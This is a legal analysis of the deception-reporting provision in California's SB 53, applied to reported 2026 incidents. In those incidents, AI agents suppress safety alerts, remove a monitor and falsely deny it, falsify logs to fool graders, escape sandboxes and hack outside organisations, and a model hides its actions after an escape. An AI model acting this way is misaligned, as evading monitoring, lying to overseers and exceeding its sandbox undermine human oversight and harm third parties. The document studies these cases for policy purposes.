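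"Material" qualifies something different in each phrase. "Materially contribute" refers to the model's share in causing the harm, so a chatbot that only corrected the spelling in a terrorist's manifesto would not meet the test. "Material risk" refers to the size of the risk, and "materially increased" to how much it has grown. A developer has to check size and growth separately, because a risk can grow a lot and still be tiny, or already be serious and grow very little.

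SB 53 gives no number for any of these, but it uses stronger words than "materially" elsewhere. Its whistleblower rules protect employees who disclose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, and a shorter deadline applies to incidents that pose an "imminent risk" of death or serious injury. The Legislature chose "materially" for the deception provision instead, so the increase can presumably be smaller, and the danger more distant, than those phrases would require.

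### An increase over what

In a hypothetical case, a developer has its own frontier model test a filter meant to stop users from getting help with biological weapons. The model reports that the filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests. Staff later repeat the test and find that the filter blocks 90%. They also find from the logs that the model recorded the extra failures but left them out of its report. Assume that the other elements of the provision are present.

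Whether the risk has "increased" depends on what it is compared with, which the law does not specify. Suppose the company's previous model had a filter that blocked only 85% of such requests. The risk has gone down compared with that model, because failures have fallen from 15% to 10%. But the developer's estimate the day before was 1%, and failures are well above that. A third comparison is with the same model behaving honestly. It would have reported 90%, but the filter would have let through just as many requests. By that comparison, the lie increased the risk only if the developer would have repaired the filter on hearing the truth.

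Another possible baseline is the working group's idea of "marginal risk", but using it would make the word "increased" redundant. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection presented marginal risk as the basis for the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, and that definition already includes the same comparison because it excludes information that people can find elsewhere.

The developer's earlier estimate of risk seems the best baseline for a duty to report deception, because this kind of deception typically makes that estimate wrong. The previous model is the worst baseline, because a company whose models became a little safer each year might never have to report anything, however badly a new model had misled it.

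### Evidence of risk or cause of risk

In the example from Senator Scott Wiener's office, the developer has to report if the lie itself "materially increases the risk" of catastrophic harm. The summary in *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* similarly refers to deceptive behaviour "that increases catastrophic risks". Both treat the deception as a cause. The statute instead requires the deception to demonstrate increased risk. That wording more naturally describes evidence, and deception can be evidence of increased risk without having caused it.

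The difference matters most when the developer catches the lie early. If staff retest the filter the next morning, before anybody outside the company has used the model, the lie has had no time to cause anything, so on a strictly causal reading there is nothing to report. That would be odd, since Wiener's office had in mind a lie the developer catches "during routine testing". A defender of the causal reading could answer that what matters is what the lie would have done if nobody had caught it, but the statute doesn't say that either.

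The evidential reading covers this case and nearly everything that the causal reading covers. Suppose the developer believed the model, released it with the weak filter, and discovered the lie two weeks later. The lie contributed to two weeks of higher risk, which satisfies the causal reading, and the discovery shows that it did, which satisfies the evidential reading.

The evidential reading could easily become too broad, though. A model that lies about one safeguard may have lied about others. If that general suspicion were enough, "materially increased catastrophic risk" would not exclude any deception that met the other conditions. The evidence therefore has to bear on one of the statute's routes to catastrophe: help with a weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or escape from control.

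The phrase "in a manner that demonstrates" could also be read in two ways. It makes more sense to consider the deception together with whatever exposed it than to require the deception to prove the increase in risk by itself. The example would fail the stricter test, because the retest revealed the true failure rate. A developer can hardly ever recognise a lie without separate evidence of the truth, so under that test the provision would almost never apply.

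"Demonstrates" also sets some standard of proof. It is stronger than "suggests", so a hunch that a model may be hiding something would not meet it. But the evidence only has to establish that the risk is higher. A developer does not have to think that a catastrophe is likely.

### Five readings and their merits

A developer could use a purely relative test and estimate how many times more probable a catastrophe has become. This fits the word "increased", which refers to change, and ratios are much easier to measure than probabilities. Nobody can say with confidence whether the yearly chance of a disaster through a given model is one in a thousand or one in a million, but a laboratory can establish that a filter fails ten times as often as it thought. The drawback is that a negligible risk can grow tenfold and still be negligible.

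An absolute test requires the risk to be large enough after the increase, whatever it was before. The text strongly supports this test because, by definition, a catastrophic risk must be a "material risk", so an increase in a smaller risk does not count unless it makes the risk material. Under this test, Cal OES would also receive fewer reports about remote dangers. However, the test leaves the decision to whoever estimates the probability, and a company that is optimistic about its models might never estimate a risk high enough to reach the threshold.

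Under the revised-estimate test, an incident counts if it shows that an existing risk was greater than the developer had reason to believe. This test fits the word "demonstrates" better than the other tests do. It also fits the rest of the statute, which relies heavily on developers' own risk assessments, so the state has an interest in learning that a model's deception has distorted one. The objection is that the risk itself need not have increased. If the filter always blocked 90%, the danger was the same before and after the retest, and only the estimate changed. A developer that never estimated its risk would also have nothing to revise. To avoid rewarding that, the risk shown by the incident should be compared with the estimate a reasonable developer would have made from the false information.

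A fourth test, which needs no probabilities, would be whether the deception disabled a safeguard on one of the routes to catastrophe or hid that the safeguard was failing. Engineers could answer this within days, and it closely matches the example from Wiener's office. But it gives the word "materially" little effect. The test would be met if a filter blocked 98.9% of requests when the model had reported 99%, or if a filter performed worse than reported but had three sound ones behind it, even though the added risk could be small in both cases.

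The fifth possibility is to use the capability thresholds in the developer's own safety framework, which SB 53 requires large developers to define. A report would be due if the deception concealed a capability that crosses one of these thresholds. Outsiders could then hold the company to a standard it chose in advance. This works well for a model that deliberately underperforms on a biology test. However, smaller developers do not have to publish a framework, and a company could narrow its legal duty by setting its thresholds high. The result is also strange in the filter example. No report would be due because the model's knowledge of biology has not changed and it has crossed no new threshold, even though the filter meant to contain that knowledge is failing.

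### The filter in numbers

Suppose that the model could help someone make a weapon, that the filter is the only safeguard, and that the risk is proportional to the filter's failure rate. The developer had estimated the annual probability of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000,000. The filter fails ten times as often as the model reported, so the corrected estimate is 1 in 100,000.

Now suppose the same thing happens with a weaker model. In tests, its answers about pathogens added little to what a search engine provides, and the developer allows for a 1% chance that the tests missed something. The starting risk is then 1% of 1 in 1 million, which is 1 in 100 million, and the leaky filter raises it to 1 in 10 million.

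| Reading | Capable model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Relative rise in probability | Report | Report |
| Absolute threshold | Report only if 1 in 100,000 is a material risk | Probably no report |
| Revised estimate of a material risk | Report if 1 in 100,000 is a material risk | Probably no report, unless the lie casts doubt on the capability tests |
| Failed safeguard | Report | Report, if the test ignores what the filter was guarding |
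| Capability threshold | No report | No report, unless new tests find the capability |
| Lie as the cause of the increase | Report only if the lie delayed a repair or led to a release | Probably no report |

The purely relative test gives the same result for both models, since the risk rises tenfold in each. This is a good reason not to rely on a ratio alone, because many people would want to know about the capable model but few would want a state emergency office to spend time on the other.

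However, the weaker model may not be as safe as it looks. The developer believes the model lacks the dangerous knowledge because it did badly on a test, but has just learned that the model lied about a different test. If the chance that the capability tests missed dangerous knowledge rises from 1% to 10%, the risk becomes 10% of 1 in 100,000, or 1 in 1,000,000. That is a hundred times the original estimate and equals the risk the developer was willing to accept from the capable model. The developer should therefore rerun the capability tests in a way the model cannot influence before deciding that the model is too weak for its lies to matter.

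Risk also may not be proportional to failures. Suppose an attacker needs only one answer and can try 100 differently worded requests, each with an independent chance of success. A filter that blocks 99% of requests lets at least one through about 63% of the time, and a filter that blocks 90% almost always does. But if the attacker needs three separate answers and has one try at each, the chance of getting all three rises from 1 in 1,000,000 with the first filter to 1 in 1,000 with the second. The same tenfold increase in the failure rate can therefore less than double the attacker's chance of success or multiply it by a thousand, depending on how the attack works. A developer that files a report, or decides against filing one, should record which kind of attack it assumed.

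### The comparison with securities law

American courts have more experience with the word "material" in securities law, where companies must not mislead investors about material facts. The leading case on uncertain events is *Basic Inc. v. Levinson*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1988. Basic had publicly denied merger talks while they were under way, and shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. The Court held that whether such talks are material depends on balancing the merger's probability against its magnitude for the company, so an unlikely merger can be material if it would transform the business.

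This is only an analogy, since SB 53 does not refer to securities law and Cal OES is not an investor. But it lets the absolute test account for the size of the harm as well as its probability. In the case of the capable model, suppose the catastrophe is an attack that would kill 60 people. A rise from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 increases expected deaths from 0.00006 a year to 0.0006, or about one death every 1,700 years. If the catastrophe is a pandemic that would kill 10 million people, the same rise increases expected deaths from 10 a year to 100. Both catastrophes meet the statute's minimum of more than 50 casualties, but it would be hard to call the second increase immaterial.

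In the same decision, the Supreme Court rejected some lower courts' rule that merger talks became material only when the parties had agreed on price and structure. The rule would have been easier to apply, but it could exclude important information. Relying only on a developer's capability thresholds has the same problem. The Court also rejected the idea that denying a fact makes it material. Similarly, a model's lie about a trivial control is not a sign of catastrophic risk merely because it is a lie.

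In securities law, materiality depends on what would matter to a reasonable investor. Under SB 53, the test would probably be what would matter to a reasonable public official, since the Legislature found that reports enable the government to "monitor, assess, and respond" to threats. An official would want to know that the only filter keeping the public from getting expert help with a weapon was failing ten times as often as its developer thought. A developer that had already repaired the filter might be less inclined to consider the failures material.

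### How the phrase entered the bill

The deception provision originally had no risk requirement. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, describes the bill as it stood on July 8. That version excluded tests designed to provoke deception, but it would have required developers to report any other deception a model used to subvert its developer's controls, whatever the danger. The filter lie would have qualified for both models, as would the coding agent's switching off its log for eleven minutes.

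LegiScan records further amendments on July 17, September 2 and September 5. The words about materially increased catastrophic risk were in the text by the September 5 amendment. The committee's September analysis repeats them without explanation and omits them from its list of the main ways lawmakers had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns.

Nobody else seems to have publicly explained the changes at the time. Wiener did not mention the deception provision when he described the amendments to the committee on September 11, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Adam Billen of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, told the same hearing that the final changes came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties. When a San Francisco Public Press reporter asked Wiener's staff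 who had made individual edits and why, a spokesperson replied that they were "unable to answer these questions" (*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*).

Still, lawmakers added the phrase in a later draft to a provision that already covered deception aimed at controls, so the phrase must exclude some deception of that kind. This counts against any reading in which subverting a control is always enough to meet the standard.

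California's wording may be partly based on New York's original RAISE Act, which the New York Legislature passed in June 2025 and the California committee compared with California's bill in July. According to the law firm Willkie's (2025) summary, New York's bill covered incidents that provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". If California's drafters condensed that phrase into "demonstrates", they intended the evidential reading. The resemblance is close, but there is no record that they did so. California's version is also stricter because it requires the increase in risk to be material, which New York's did not.

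### Purpose and the weight of Wiener's example

Courts must construe SB 53 "liberally" to "effectuate its purposes", and the Legislature stated its intent "to create more transparency". The findings refer to "ongoing and emerging risks" and to capabilities that "may pose a threat", wording that suits early warning. Both committee analyses describe the reporting system as a way to catch potential harms before they become catastrophes. All of this favours reporting in doubtful cases.

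A court cannot read "materially increased catastrophic risk" so liberally that the phrase has no effect. The findings also call for a balance between the technology's benefits and its "material risks". A developer facing a fine would also argue that it deserved fair notice of what the law required.

The example from Wiener's office is helpful but carries limited legal weight. California courts are reluctant to rely on what an individual legislator believed a bill meant, even if that legislator wrote the bill. In *California Teachers Association v. San Diego Community College District* (1981), the state's Supreme Court explained that courts can consider a legislator's statement if it recounts legislative discussions, but not if it expresses a personal opinion. Wiener's office published the example in a press release in the week after the bill passed, so no legislator could have relied on it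 when voting. The example is better evidence of the kind of incident the law was meant to cover than of whether the lie must cause the increase in risk.

On the most defensible reading, a developer should report when the incident, together with the investigation that exposed it, shows both that the risk is materially higher than the developer had reason to believe and that the corrected risk is itself large enough to be material. This reading gives effect to "demonstrates", "increased" and both uses of "material" that concern the size of the risk. The developer should therefore report the filter lie for the capable model, at least if the possible harm is very large. It need not report the lie for the weaker model unless new tests undermine the belief that the model is weak. A company could argue in good faith for a narrower reading.

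### What developers' own documents offer

SB 53 requires a large developer's published framework to describe how the developer identifies critical safety incidents, but not to define "materially increased". The frameworks do contain thresholds, mostly about capability. The committee's July analysis quoted two examples from 2025. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro described a "critical capability level" for hacking, which a model would reach if it significantly assisted high-impact cyberattacks and so reduced their overall cost by "an order of magnitude or more". OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini reported that the company's models were close to being able to "meaningfully help novices create known biological threats", which would cross its "high risk threshold".

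Both documents predate the phrase in SB 53, so neither interprets it. OpenAI's "meaningfully" is no more exact than "materially", but Google's figure gives some indication of what might count. Google treated a tenfold change as significant, and failures rose by the same factor in the filter example, though Google was measuring the cost of an attack rather than its probability.

Thresholds of this kind help a developer judge how dangerous a model would be without safeguards, but they are less useful when a model has lied about whether its safeguards work. Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report is more relevant because it includes sections on whether deception had distorted the safety evidence. That question is very close to the revised-estimate test, although Anthropic was assessing its own model, not deciding whether to file a report with the state.

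### Who can settle the meaning

Cal OES receives the reports, but SB 53 gives it no express power to define the phrase. The act authorises it to adopt regulations only to accept a federal reporting standard in place of California's. The agency could presumably publish informal guidance, but a court would not have to follow it. The Department of Technology's annual advice to lawmakers covers only the definitions of frontier models and their developers, not those of "critical safety incident" and "catastrophic risk".

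Earlier drafts would not have solved this. They let the attorney general adopt regulations only to update the definition of a "large developer", and Wiener told the September hearing that the attorney general would lose even that power. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the September 2 version, quotes an objection to the definition of catastrophic risk from the Chamber of Progress, the industry association that opposed the bill. The association said the standard was vague, lacked "clear and objective thresholds" and left room for "subjective interpretation". Part of this objection was to wording that is not in the final act, but it applies at least as well to "materially increased", which still has no threshold.

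That leaves the courts and the Legislature to clarify the phrase. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, and only against a large developer, so a court probably won't interpret the phrase unless the attorney general learns of an unreported incident and sues. Until then, each developer has to interpret it for itself. The reporting form must include a question about why the incident qualifies, so every filing will contain some argument about what the phrase means. But the filings are exempt from the public records law, so one company cannot easily learn from another's.

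A federal law might not make the phrase clearer. *The FRONTIER Act*, a federal bill from Rep. Trahan's office, repeats California's wording almost word for word. If it became law and Cal OES accepted it as a substitute for the state's rules, developers would still have to interpret the same phrase under a different statute.

### The New York wording

New York's amended RAISE Act has also caused confusion. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), describes one form of catastrophic risk as a model evading its developer's or user's control "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". If that were the law, the definition would be circular, because a developer would need to know what catastrophic risk was before it could apply the definition.

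Wiley's summary seems to have attached the phrase about increased risk to the wrong item, so a developer should work from the statute. In the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the item on evading control ends with "frontier developer or user", as it does in California. The phrase appears only later, in the definition of a critical safety incident, where it applies to deception. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) also describes the two states' definitions of catastrophic risk as identical.

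New York differs from California in who can interpret the phrase. Its act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can adopt any rules needed to implement the law. From January 2027, that office could specify a baseline, a minimum probability or a list of safeguards whose failure always counts. Such a rule would have no force in California, but because the two states' definitions match, a company that has to apply it to an incident in New York would find it awkward to tell California that the same words meant something else.

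## Applying the test to incidents in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a series of incidents in which their models weakened safety monitoring or broke into other companies' computers. In the incident closest to SB 53's deception provision, an agent removed a monitor from some code and then denied doing so. Other incidents were more destructive, and OpenAI has not named anyone outside the company who was harmed by this one.

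The companies have not said how much computing power they used to train the models involved. But the models were all among the most capable of the year, so it is reasonable to treat them as frontier models.

### Safety alerts suppressed on October 3

On October 20, OpenAI reported that two of its coding agents had weakened the system it uses to detect misbehaviour by its models. Both agents were doing ordinary engineering work inside the company, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026).

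The first agent ran on a model called GPT-6.1 Sol. A researcher asked it to build evaluation tasks from feedback that employees had left on Slack, and told it not to post anything there. The software it was working on included a monitor that sends automatic safety alerts. When the monitor stalled, the agent considered whether the ban on messages covered those alerts and decided that it did not. A subagent (a second agent working under the first) agreed and warned against silencing the alerts. The first agent then changed its mind and ordered the subagent to suppress them. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no person received an alert. The agent told the researcher only that no messages had gone out.

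That statement was true, so it is doubtful whether any deception occurred. The agent may have applied an instruction too broadly and then accurately reported that it had obeyed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reported a similar explanation from OpenAI, which said that the agents in both October cases had "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission" to weaken the safeguards.

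But the statement also left out part of the truth. The researcher wanted to keep the agent from bothering colleagues and had no reason to suspect that safety alerts had stopped as well. Under California's civil law of deceit, a true statement can be deceitful if leaving out other facts makes it misleading. The people who should have received the alerts were worse off, because they would normally take silence to mean that the monitor had found nothing. However, the agent left the monitor's records intact, and anyone who looked at them would have seen the findings.

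The agent's change of mind is hard to interpret. It had already worked out the sensible reading of the instruction, so ignorance alone does not explain the change, but an honest worker can also reconsider an instruction and get it wrong. It would help to know how the agent treats the same instruction when safety is not at stake. If it would also have silenced a notice that a job had finished, it probably just takes "no messages" literally, but if it silences only safety alerts, the instruction looks like a pretext. OpenAI says it has no "satisfying explanation" for now. It plans to build paired evaluations, rerun the agents from the same point and examine the models' internal activity to find out whether they failed to grasp why monitoring matters or tend to evade it.

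The same doubt affects the words "to subvert". The agent did weaken OpenAI's monitoring, but if it was only following a rule as it understood it, it did not do so to escape oversight. The target is clearer, because the alerts were meant for the company's security team, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*.

The exclusion for elicitation tests does not apply, because the agent was building tests rather than taking one, although The Straits Times described the work as "an internal testing task".

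OpenAI has not disclosed what the monitor recorded while the alerts were off. If a missed alert had concerned an agent attacking a computer network, the case for a report would be much stronger. Without a missed alert of that kind, a stalled alert system whose records survived probably does not demonstrate a material increase in catastrophic risk.

### The monitor removed on October 6

The second agent ran on GPT-6 Astra. A user asked it to copy some code for running models from an existing example, without changing the user's current tools. Another agent had already told Astra never to disable the monitor. When Astra handed the job to a subagent, it softened that rule to monitoring "as appropriate" to the example. Both agents treated this as permission to drop the monitor. They also replaced an automatic check that had guaranteed monitoring with one that required the monitor to be absent.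 Astra reported that the work was done without mentioning any of this. When the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, Astra said it had not.

Astra said "I did not remove an enabled monitor from it", according to The News International's *OpenAI admits AI agents weakened internal safety monitors and falsely denied it*. Because of the word "enabled", the sentence could be literally true and still mislead the user if the monitor was in the code but not switched on. OpenAI treats the denial as false. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at the company, wrote that Astra "lied", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*.

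Astra may have made an honest mistake, since models sometimes misdescribe their earlier work and a subagent did part of this job. However, Astra itself had rewritten the monitoring rule, and OpenAI says the agents considered whether to keep the safeguard. If Astra had lost track, it could have checked the code before answering. Under the Civil Code, a denial without reasonable grounds can be deceit even if the speaker believes it. This element is therefore met unless a court required proof that the model planned to mislead.

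The deception was also against the developer. The user was working on an internal OpenAI task and asked about a safety monitor, so the false answer misled the company about its own oversight. This case is clearer than the earlier example, in which the engineer received a false report without having asked about the log.

Accounts differ on whose monitor the agent removed. The Korea Times wrote that it had stripped out "its own monitor", whereas Williams described monitoring in "the user's code". The provision protects the developer's monitoring of any model, so the element is met either way. The difference matters more for motive. An agent does not escape observation by removing the monitor from somebody else's software, so it is less likely that it was trying to hide.

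A lawyer for the developer could also object that Astra's lie did not remove the monitor, which was already gone when Astra denied removing it. But a monitor stays out only until someone restores it, and the user was apparently trying to find out whether that was necessary. Astra's first report, which omitted the removal, and its later denial both made a repair less likely. It would be odd if a model could avoid the provision by disabling a safeguard before lying about it.

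Nobody had designed the job to provoke deception, so the exclusion does not apply, and catastrophic risk is the only element seriously in doubt.

### Whether the missing monitor increased the risk enough

No automatic system stopped the run in either October case, and OpenAI gave neither case its highest severity rating, P0, the only one that alerts its security team immediately. The lack of a P0 rating is some evidence that staff who knew the facts saw no emergency. It does not settle the legal question, because P0 measures urgency by OpenAI's own standards and the deception provision does not require an emergency. Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, adds that the company listed no affected outside parties, but the provision does not require any.

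The danger the monitor was guarding against matters more. OpenAI has rated Astra as meeting its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and has acknowledged that it is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the statute, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight is one of the ways a catastrophe can arise, and companies rely heavily on monitoring to oversee thousands of agents at once.

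OpenAI had also seen several other cases in which a monitored agent started new software with monitoring turned off. The company said that those cases had "exposed a gap" in how it enforces monitoring of the software its agents launch. None of them would be reportable on its own, because OpenAI has not said that the agents deceived anyone, but they make it harder to dismiss Astra's conduct as an isolated incident. OpenAI has since instructed the program that reviews its coding agents' actions to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to automatically shut down any kind of workload that lacks an adequate safety case for its monitoring.

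OpenAI's safety overview of Astra contains evidence on the other side. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra misbehaves less often, a missing monitor is less dangerous. But the flags cover only detected misbehaviour, and a model that is harder to monitor may also receive fewer flags for that reason. Even a real improvement on an earlier model would not show whether the risk was higher than OpenAI had reason to believe.

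The public accounts leave out the most useful fact, which is what ran without the monitor and for how long. Suppose the new code had gone into use, running a model with strong hacking skills for hundreds of agents, and the user had asked about the monitor a month later. OpenAI would then have had a month of unsupervised activity by a dangerous model, partly hidden by a lie, and should have filed a report. If the user had asked the same afternoon, before anyone ran the code, the lie would have shown only that Astra is capable of such deception. That would probably not be enough under the most defensible reading of the risk element, which requires the corrected risk to be both materially higher than expected and large enough to matter.

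A broader test would have easily covered both October cases. The Vanguard USA reported that three US agencies published voluntary practices for handling "control incidents" on October 16. The agencies define these as significant actions that an AI agent takes without being instructed to and that compromise the measures its operator uses to limit or oversee it. This definition does not require deception or any link to a catastrophe.

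### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's most serious known incident of 2026 happened in July, during a test of how well two models could find and exploit security flaws. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that OpenAI describes as comparable to Sol in scale. The test ran in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

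According to OpenAI's technical report, agents running on the models found ways out of the sandbox and onto the internet from July 8. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They gained administrator-level access to some of those systems and copied four private collections of code.

The agents were looking for the answers to the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and announced it on July 21.

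### Why so serious an event may fall outside the law

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a state hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Three of the four parts of the definition of a critical safety incident support that conclusion.

The parts on model weights and loss of control both require a death or an injury, and nobody has reported one. OpenAI had lost control of the agents in any ordinary sense, but that alone does not satisfy the part on loss of control.

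The remaining part covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and either would satisfy the conduct element of the definition of catastrophic risk. But the definition also requires casualties or damage far beyond anything in OpenAI's account. The risk of a disaster normally materialises when the disaster happens, though the wording leaves a little room to argue that a catastrophic risk materialised on a small scale and that any resulting harm should count.

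KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a different explanation, that the law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm and "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Both claims overstate the law's limits. The law also has a provision on deception, and in the text enacted by the California Legislature, the exclusion for evaluations applies only to that provision. If a model killed someone during a test, the developer would still have to report it. Even within the deception provision, the exclusion does not cover a test merely because the test measures hacking skill, as OpenAI's did.

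The attack is therefore outside the law only if it also does not meet the terms of the deception provision, and its having begun in a test does not determine whether it meets them.

### Whether the agents deceived OpenAI

OpenAI published its technical report on August 26, about two weeks after the hearing. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) highlighted its finding that some agents had tried to conceal their behaviour. According to OpenAI, the models sometimes tried to erase or falsify records of their work so that they would not appear to have cheated, and this aim was explicit in their written reasoning. An independent report from the research organisation METR also found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, Mission Local reported. Because of the models' written reasoning, the evidence of intent is better here than in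 either October case.

It is less clear that the deception was directed at the developer's controls or monitoring. OpenAI found little evidence that the models tried to mislead human reviewers; the models were trying to fool the automated graders that scored the test. Fooling a grader can be a way of fooling the developer that uses it, but a program that only marks answers right or wrong doesn't control or monitor anything. Still, the models were trying to hide their cheating, which makes sense only if they expected a check for it, and such a check is a form of monitoring. OpenAI could reply that the models were only trying to get a better score, which is probably true, but they would still have been subverting the check to do so.

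The attempts also failed, as far as OpenAI could tell. None of the tampering it observed changed the records its graders and monitors received. This helps OpenAI only if the provision does not count failed attempts, which is the less natural reading.

OpenAI might instead argue that the exclusion applies because concealment is part of hacking, so a hacking test is designed to elicit both. That argument would be more convincing if the test had given credit for stealth. The test was meant to show whether a model could exploit a flaw by itself, and hiding a stolen answer from the grader defeated that purpose.

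The attack certainly revealed a greater risk than OpenAI had expected. The company called it the first known case of a group of automated agents going on the attack without authorisation. However, the attack revealed the risk, while the deception was about cheating. A strict reader would say that the break-in would have been just as alarming if the agents had been honest with the grader, so the deception did not occur "in a manner that demonstrates" increased risk. Others could reply that if the deception had worked, OpenAI would have counted stolen answers as honest ones and might have missed a sign that its agents were getting out. That reply is strongest for any agent that took part in the attack and tried to fool the grader about it.

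Snow's answer is therefore sound for three parts of the definition and less certain for the fourth. Snow also answered before OpenAI had published what it knew about concealment. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true but does not address whether these agents deceived their developer. OpenAI has since called for a stronger law.

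### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic looked for similar cases among its own tests and announced the first three on July 30, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It disclosed a fourth in September. In all four, a Claude model was taking a hacking test built by the same outside partner. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected, and it attacked real organisations.

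Anthropic's later assessment describes how the incidents differed:

- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software, which 15 systems installed, and used what it obtained to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outside accounts, but stopped when it realised that they were real.
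- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that suited their task, but it found no attempt to conceal their actions or evade oversight. If that is right, the deception provision does not apply to any of the four, however much damage the models did. Mythos 5 did deceive the people who installed its software, because they presumably thought it was safe. But they were outsiders, and the provision covers only deception of the developer. The models also did not trick anyone to reach the internet, since the connection was already open.

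The finding is least certain for Mythos 5. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. When Anthropic reran the model from various points with clearer evidence, it generally continued the attack and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Tests of the model's internal activity gave weak evidence that its statements did not always match its internal state. Anthropic then tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed this incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the attack as having no real consequences.

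The available evidence does not show that Mythos 5 wrote those statements to get past a monitor, which would have meant deceiving its developer. The monitors it would have fooled were new ones that Anthropic tested afterwards. Anthropic also found that this kind of biased reasoning did not become more common over the course of training, so there is no sign that training rewarded it. It is more troubling that the model admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers, which suggests it adjusts what it says to its audience. However, Anthropic was testing the model's honesty at the time, so the exclusion might apply to that behaviour.

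Anthropic has already revised its account once. In July it said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' statements. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently and could reach a different conclusion. The finding also does not cover a separate incident, which the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Mythos 5 and which Anthropic planned to assess later.

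The risk element might well have been met. When Anthropic recreated one of the tests, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment this serious. A developer that learns this about its model has good reason to raise its estimate of catastrophic risk. But without deception, Anthropic would have had nothing to report under this provision of SB 53, which does not cover increased risk alone.

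### The Mythos escape in April

An earlier case from Anthropic comes closer to deception. In April, KQED reported, a researcher challenged an early version of the Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message back. It did so, then went further and found a way to reach the wider internet. The model also tried to hide its actions, according to reports at the time.

If the model hid its actions from Anthropic's staff, that would be a deceptive technique against the developer. Whether the provision covers it depends mostly on the exclusion. Anthropic could argue that challenging a model to escape tests whether it can defeat its controls, and that anyone told to escape would try not to be noticed. On that view, the test was designed to elicit the hiding as well as the escape.

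The statute's exact words support the other side. The excluded behaviour is the use of deception to subvert controls, and the researcher had asked for an escape and a message, not deception. The best answer probably depends on what the model was hiding. If it was hiding the escape it had been told to make, the request provoked the concealment, and the exclusion should apply. The exclusion is much harder to justify if the model was hiding something the researcher had not asked for, such as the further steps it took to reach the internet.

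Even then, Anthropic would have to consider the risk. A model that can leave a sealed environment and hide what it does afterwards is more dangerous than one that can only leave. But this was an early version, and the researcher expected it to try to escape.

### The cases compared

A case falls within the deception provision only if it satisfies every column of this table.

| Case | Deceptive techniques | Against the developer | To subvert controls or monitoring | Outside a test designed to elicit this | Materially increased catastrophic risk |
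|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, October 3 | Arguable: a true but partial report | Yes | In effect, but purpose unclear | Yes | Probably not, on the public facts |
| GPT-6 Astra, October 6 | Yes, unless the law requires planning | Yes | Yes, though motive unclear | Yes | Arguable: depends on what ran unmonitored |
| OpenAI models, attack on Hugging Face, July | Yes: attempts to falsify records | Probably: through automated graders | Arguable | Probably | Risk clear, but link to the deception arguable |
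| Claude models, four incidents | None found; some doubt about Mythos 5 | No: any deception was of outsiders | No | Yes: hacking tests | Arguable, but irrelevant without deception |
| Early Mythos model, April | Yes, if it hid its actions as reported | Yes, if it hid them from staff | Probably | Arguable: a researcher requested the escape | Arguable |

### Whether anyone told the state

It is not publicly known whether OpenAI or Anthropic reported any of these cases to Cal OES. Snow's statement means the agency did not think OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI may have filed a report anyway. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the attack, but did not name the authorities.

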